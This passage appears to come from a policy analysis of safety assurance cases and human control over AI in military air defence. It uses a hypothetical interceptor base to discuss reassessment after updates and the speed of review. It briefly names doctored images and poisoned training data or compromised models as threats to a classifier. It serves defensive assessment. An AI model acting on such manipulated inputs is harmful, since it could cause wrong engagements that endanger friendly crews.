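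The work has three phases. The team first describes the system, writes the claims and agrees who will review the case. It then tests the system, fixes problems and tests again until the reviewers accept the main claim. Once the system is in use, the team monitors it and reassesses it at regular intervals, after major changes and when new risks appear.

Kapusta and colleagues want to bring together offices that usually work separately. In one of their examples, a safety board confirms that a robot's mechanical parts are reliable and security testers look for known software weaknesses, but neither group checks whether a doctored image could make the robot move dangerously.

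Part of a case for the air base might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The operator can check every track and veto in time in 99% of engagements | 299 simulator runs without a late veto | A longer link delay, a new console, shorter training |
| The classifier rarely labels a friendly helicopter hostile | Trials with local helicopters by day and night | Retraining, a new type of helicopter |
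| The launcher follows the specified rule when the link drops | Tests that cut the link at every second of the countdown | New launcher software |

The last column, an addition to the framework, shows which evidence a later change would invalidate. Retraining the classifier would require new helicopter trials but not new launcher tests. It might also require some new timing runs, because operators may take longer over labels they do not yet trust.

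The framework leaves the organisation to decide who accepts the case and how much risk is acceptable. Kapusta and colleagues also acknowledge that it will need more detail for practical use. A deeper problem is that people who set out to argue that a system is safe may stop looking for reasons why it isn't. A British Nimrod patrol aircraft had a safety case, prepared between 2001 and 2005, but in 2006 it caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the case had missed the danger, and that those involved had widely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. A project can reduce this risk by paying a separate team to look for flaws in the case.

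### Reassessment after a change

Under HFM-330's life-cycle approach, people have to maintain human control for as long as a system is in use, which is why Boardman and McNeish want reviews after retraining or a move.

Both national policies cover later changes to a system or its use. Under JSP 936, a team must test an updated AI for its old behaviour as well as its new behaviour and, when the context of use changes, must re-examine how people exercise control. Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon that has passed the senior review needs another if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved. A weapon exempt from that review, like the air base's, has no earlier approval to compare changes against, but it remains subject to monitoring and further testing.

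Moving a system to a new site can change its risk more than updating it does. Suppose the base sends its system, unchanged, to an airfield beside a city hospital, where 400 friendly flights a year cross the sector instead of 40. On the earlier assumptions, the expected number of wrong shots rises from 0.53 to 5.3 a year. The true figure could be higher, because the classifier was not trained on the hospital's helicopters.

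A quick review is hard during an operation, so the base could agree in advance on a fallback, such as firing only after approval. The fallback would apply from the day of the move until the review is complete.

### How an analysis loses its influence

The analysis may come too late to change the design. Under Directive 3000.09, formal development of most weapons begins after a preliminary design review, so even the first senior review covers a design that already exists in outline. At the air base, the interceptor's battery creates a point of no return one second before launch. Engineers can choose another battery early on, but later they have to take that second out of the operator's time.

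Suppliers may also withhold details of their models. A buyer without access to those details can still run its own helicopter recordings through the classifier, but it cannot tell whether the training data included helicopters at night or, as Lugo and Davis note, whether a failure came from poisoned data or a compromised model. Buyers have the most bargaining power before they sign, and JSP 936 advises British teams to cover access to data, algorithms and models in the contract. It also requires them to make suppliers demonstrate their competence. Burges Salmon, a law firm, refers suppliers to the Defence AI Centre's handbook for an indication of the evidence the ministry expects.

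A vendor's update to a commercial model can immediately make the analysis out of date. Lugo and Davis point to a White House budget office memorandum, M-25-22, which supports contract terms on independent testing, returning to an earlier version, and standards that a new version must meet before deployment. The memorandum exempts national security systems, which would probably include a targeting tool, so a programme office may have to add these terms on its own initiative. Repeating the 299-run timing test for monthly updates would take about 600 hours a year, because each test takes about 50 hours at ten minutes a run. Freezing the model avoids the repeated tests but delays security fixes.

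Urgent purchases leave less time for every stage. Under the US waiver, a project can skip the senior review but must still test the weapon and review its legality, both of which are harder to do well in a hurry. JSP 936 lets a project depart from requirements it cannot meet if it assesses and manages the extra risk.

Decision support tools can fall outside the weapons rules. Directive 3000.09 does not apply to systems that are not weapons, so software that proposes a thousand targets a day may need no senior review. Klonowska has argued that Article 36 reviews should cover such tools, since the treaty mentions means and methods of warfare as well as weapons. JSP 936 is stronger because it requires human control for AI in general, recommends identifying other sources of information wherever AI advises an operator, and calls for extra expert checks on output that supports risky decisions. This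 broader coverage matters because a review of the munition used in the Minab strike would not have examined the reported problems with target data and warnings.

There seems to be no detailed public account of a defence programme in which an analysis of lost human control over AI changed a design or stopped a purchase. Secrecy may explain part of this. There are two close cases. Leveson says the STPA of US missile defence delayed deployment by six months, but that system did not involve modern AI. The US Army's analysis of launched effects found missing interfaces. The UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) name the British Army and the Submarine Delivery Agency as frontrunners in applying JSP 936, but early adoption does not show that any decision changed. A ministry could help by publishing a few anonymised register entries with the design changes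 that followed.

### Speed and stricter gates

The best argument for speed is that delay also leads to deaths. Suppose the air base is in a war zone and faces two drone raids a month, one in five of which kills people or destroys aircraft. If the new system would stop them all, six more months of review would allow an expected 2.4 successful attacks. The unimproved system would fire an expected 0.27 or so wrong shots over the same period, so a commander could reasonably want it at once.

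At a peacetime base where one raid is expected in ten years, the same delay allows about 0.01 more successful attacks and still prevents 0.27 wrong shots. The case for speed therefore depends on the threat to a particular base, which a national order to accelerate cannot reflect.

Supporters of stricter gates can argue that the people who bear the risk often have no part in accepting it. A rescue crew, for example, has no say in a waiver. Officials may also worry more about immediate blame for failing to stop a raid than about blame years later for a wrong shot. The total number of errors also grows when many bases buy the same product. If 50 bases installed the unimproved system under similar conditions, the expected total would be about 27 wrong shots a year.

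It is also unclear how much the existing gates delay acquisition. If no weapon had been required to undergo the US senior review by 2019, the review itself had not delayed any weapon by then, although the prospect of it may have discouraged some proposals. Kapusta and colleagues attribute slow adoption partly to uncertainty about what testing and assurance a system needs. Clear gates could therefore speed up some purchases.

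An approval with an expiry date would partly satisfy both arguments. The air base could field its system for 90 days, with automatic fire allowed only inside the closed zone and approval to fire required everywhere else. The permission would then lapse unless the system had passed its acceptance test. Because the supplier and the base would both need the test result by that date, they would have more reason to hurry the test than under an open-ended waiver.
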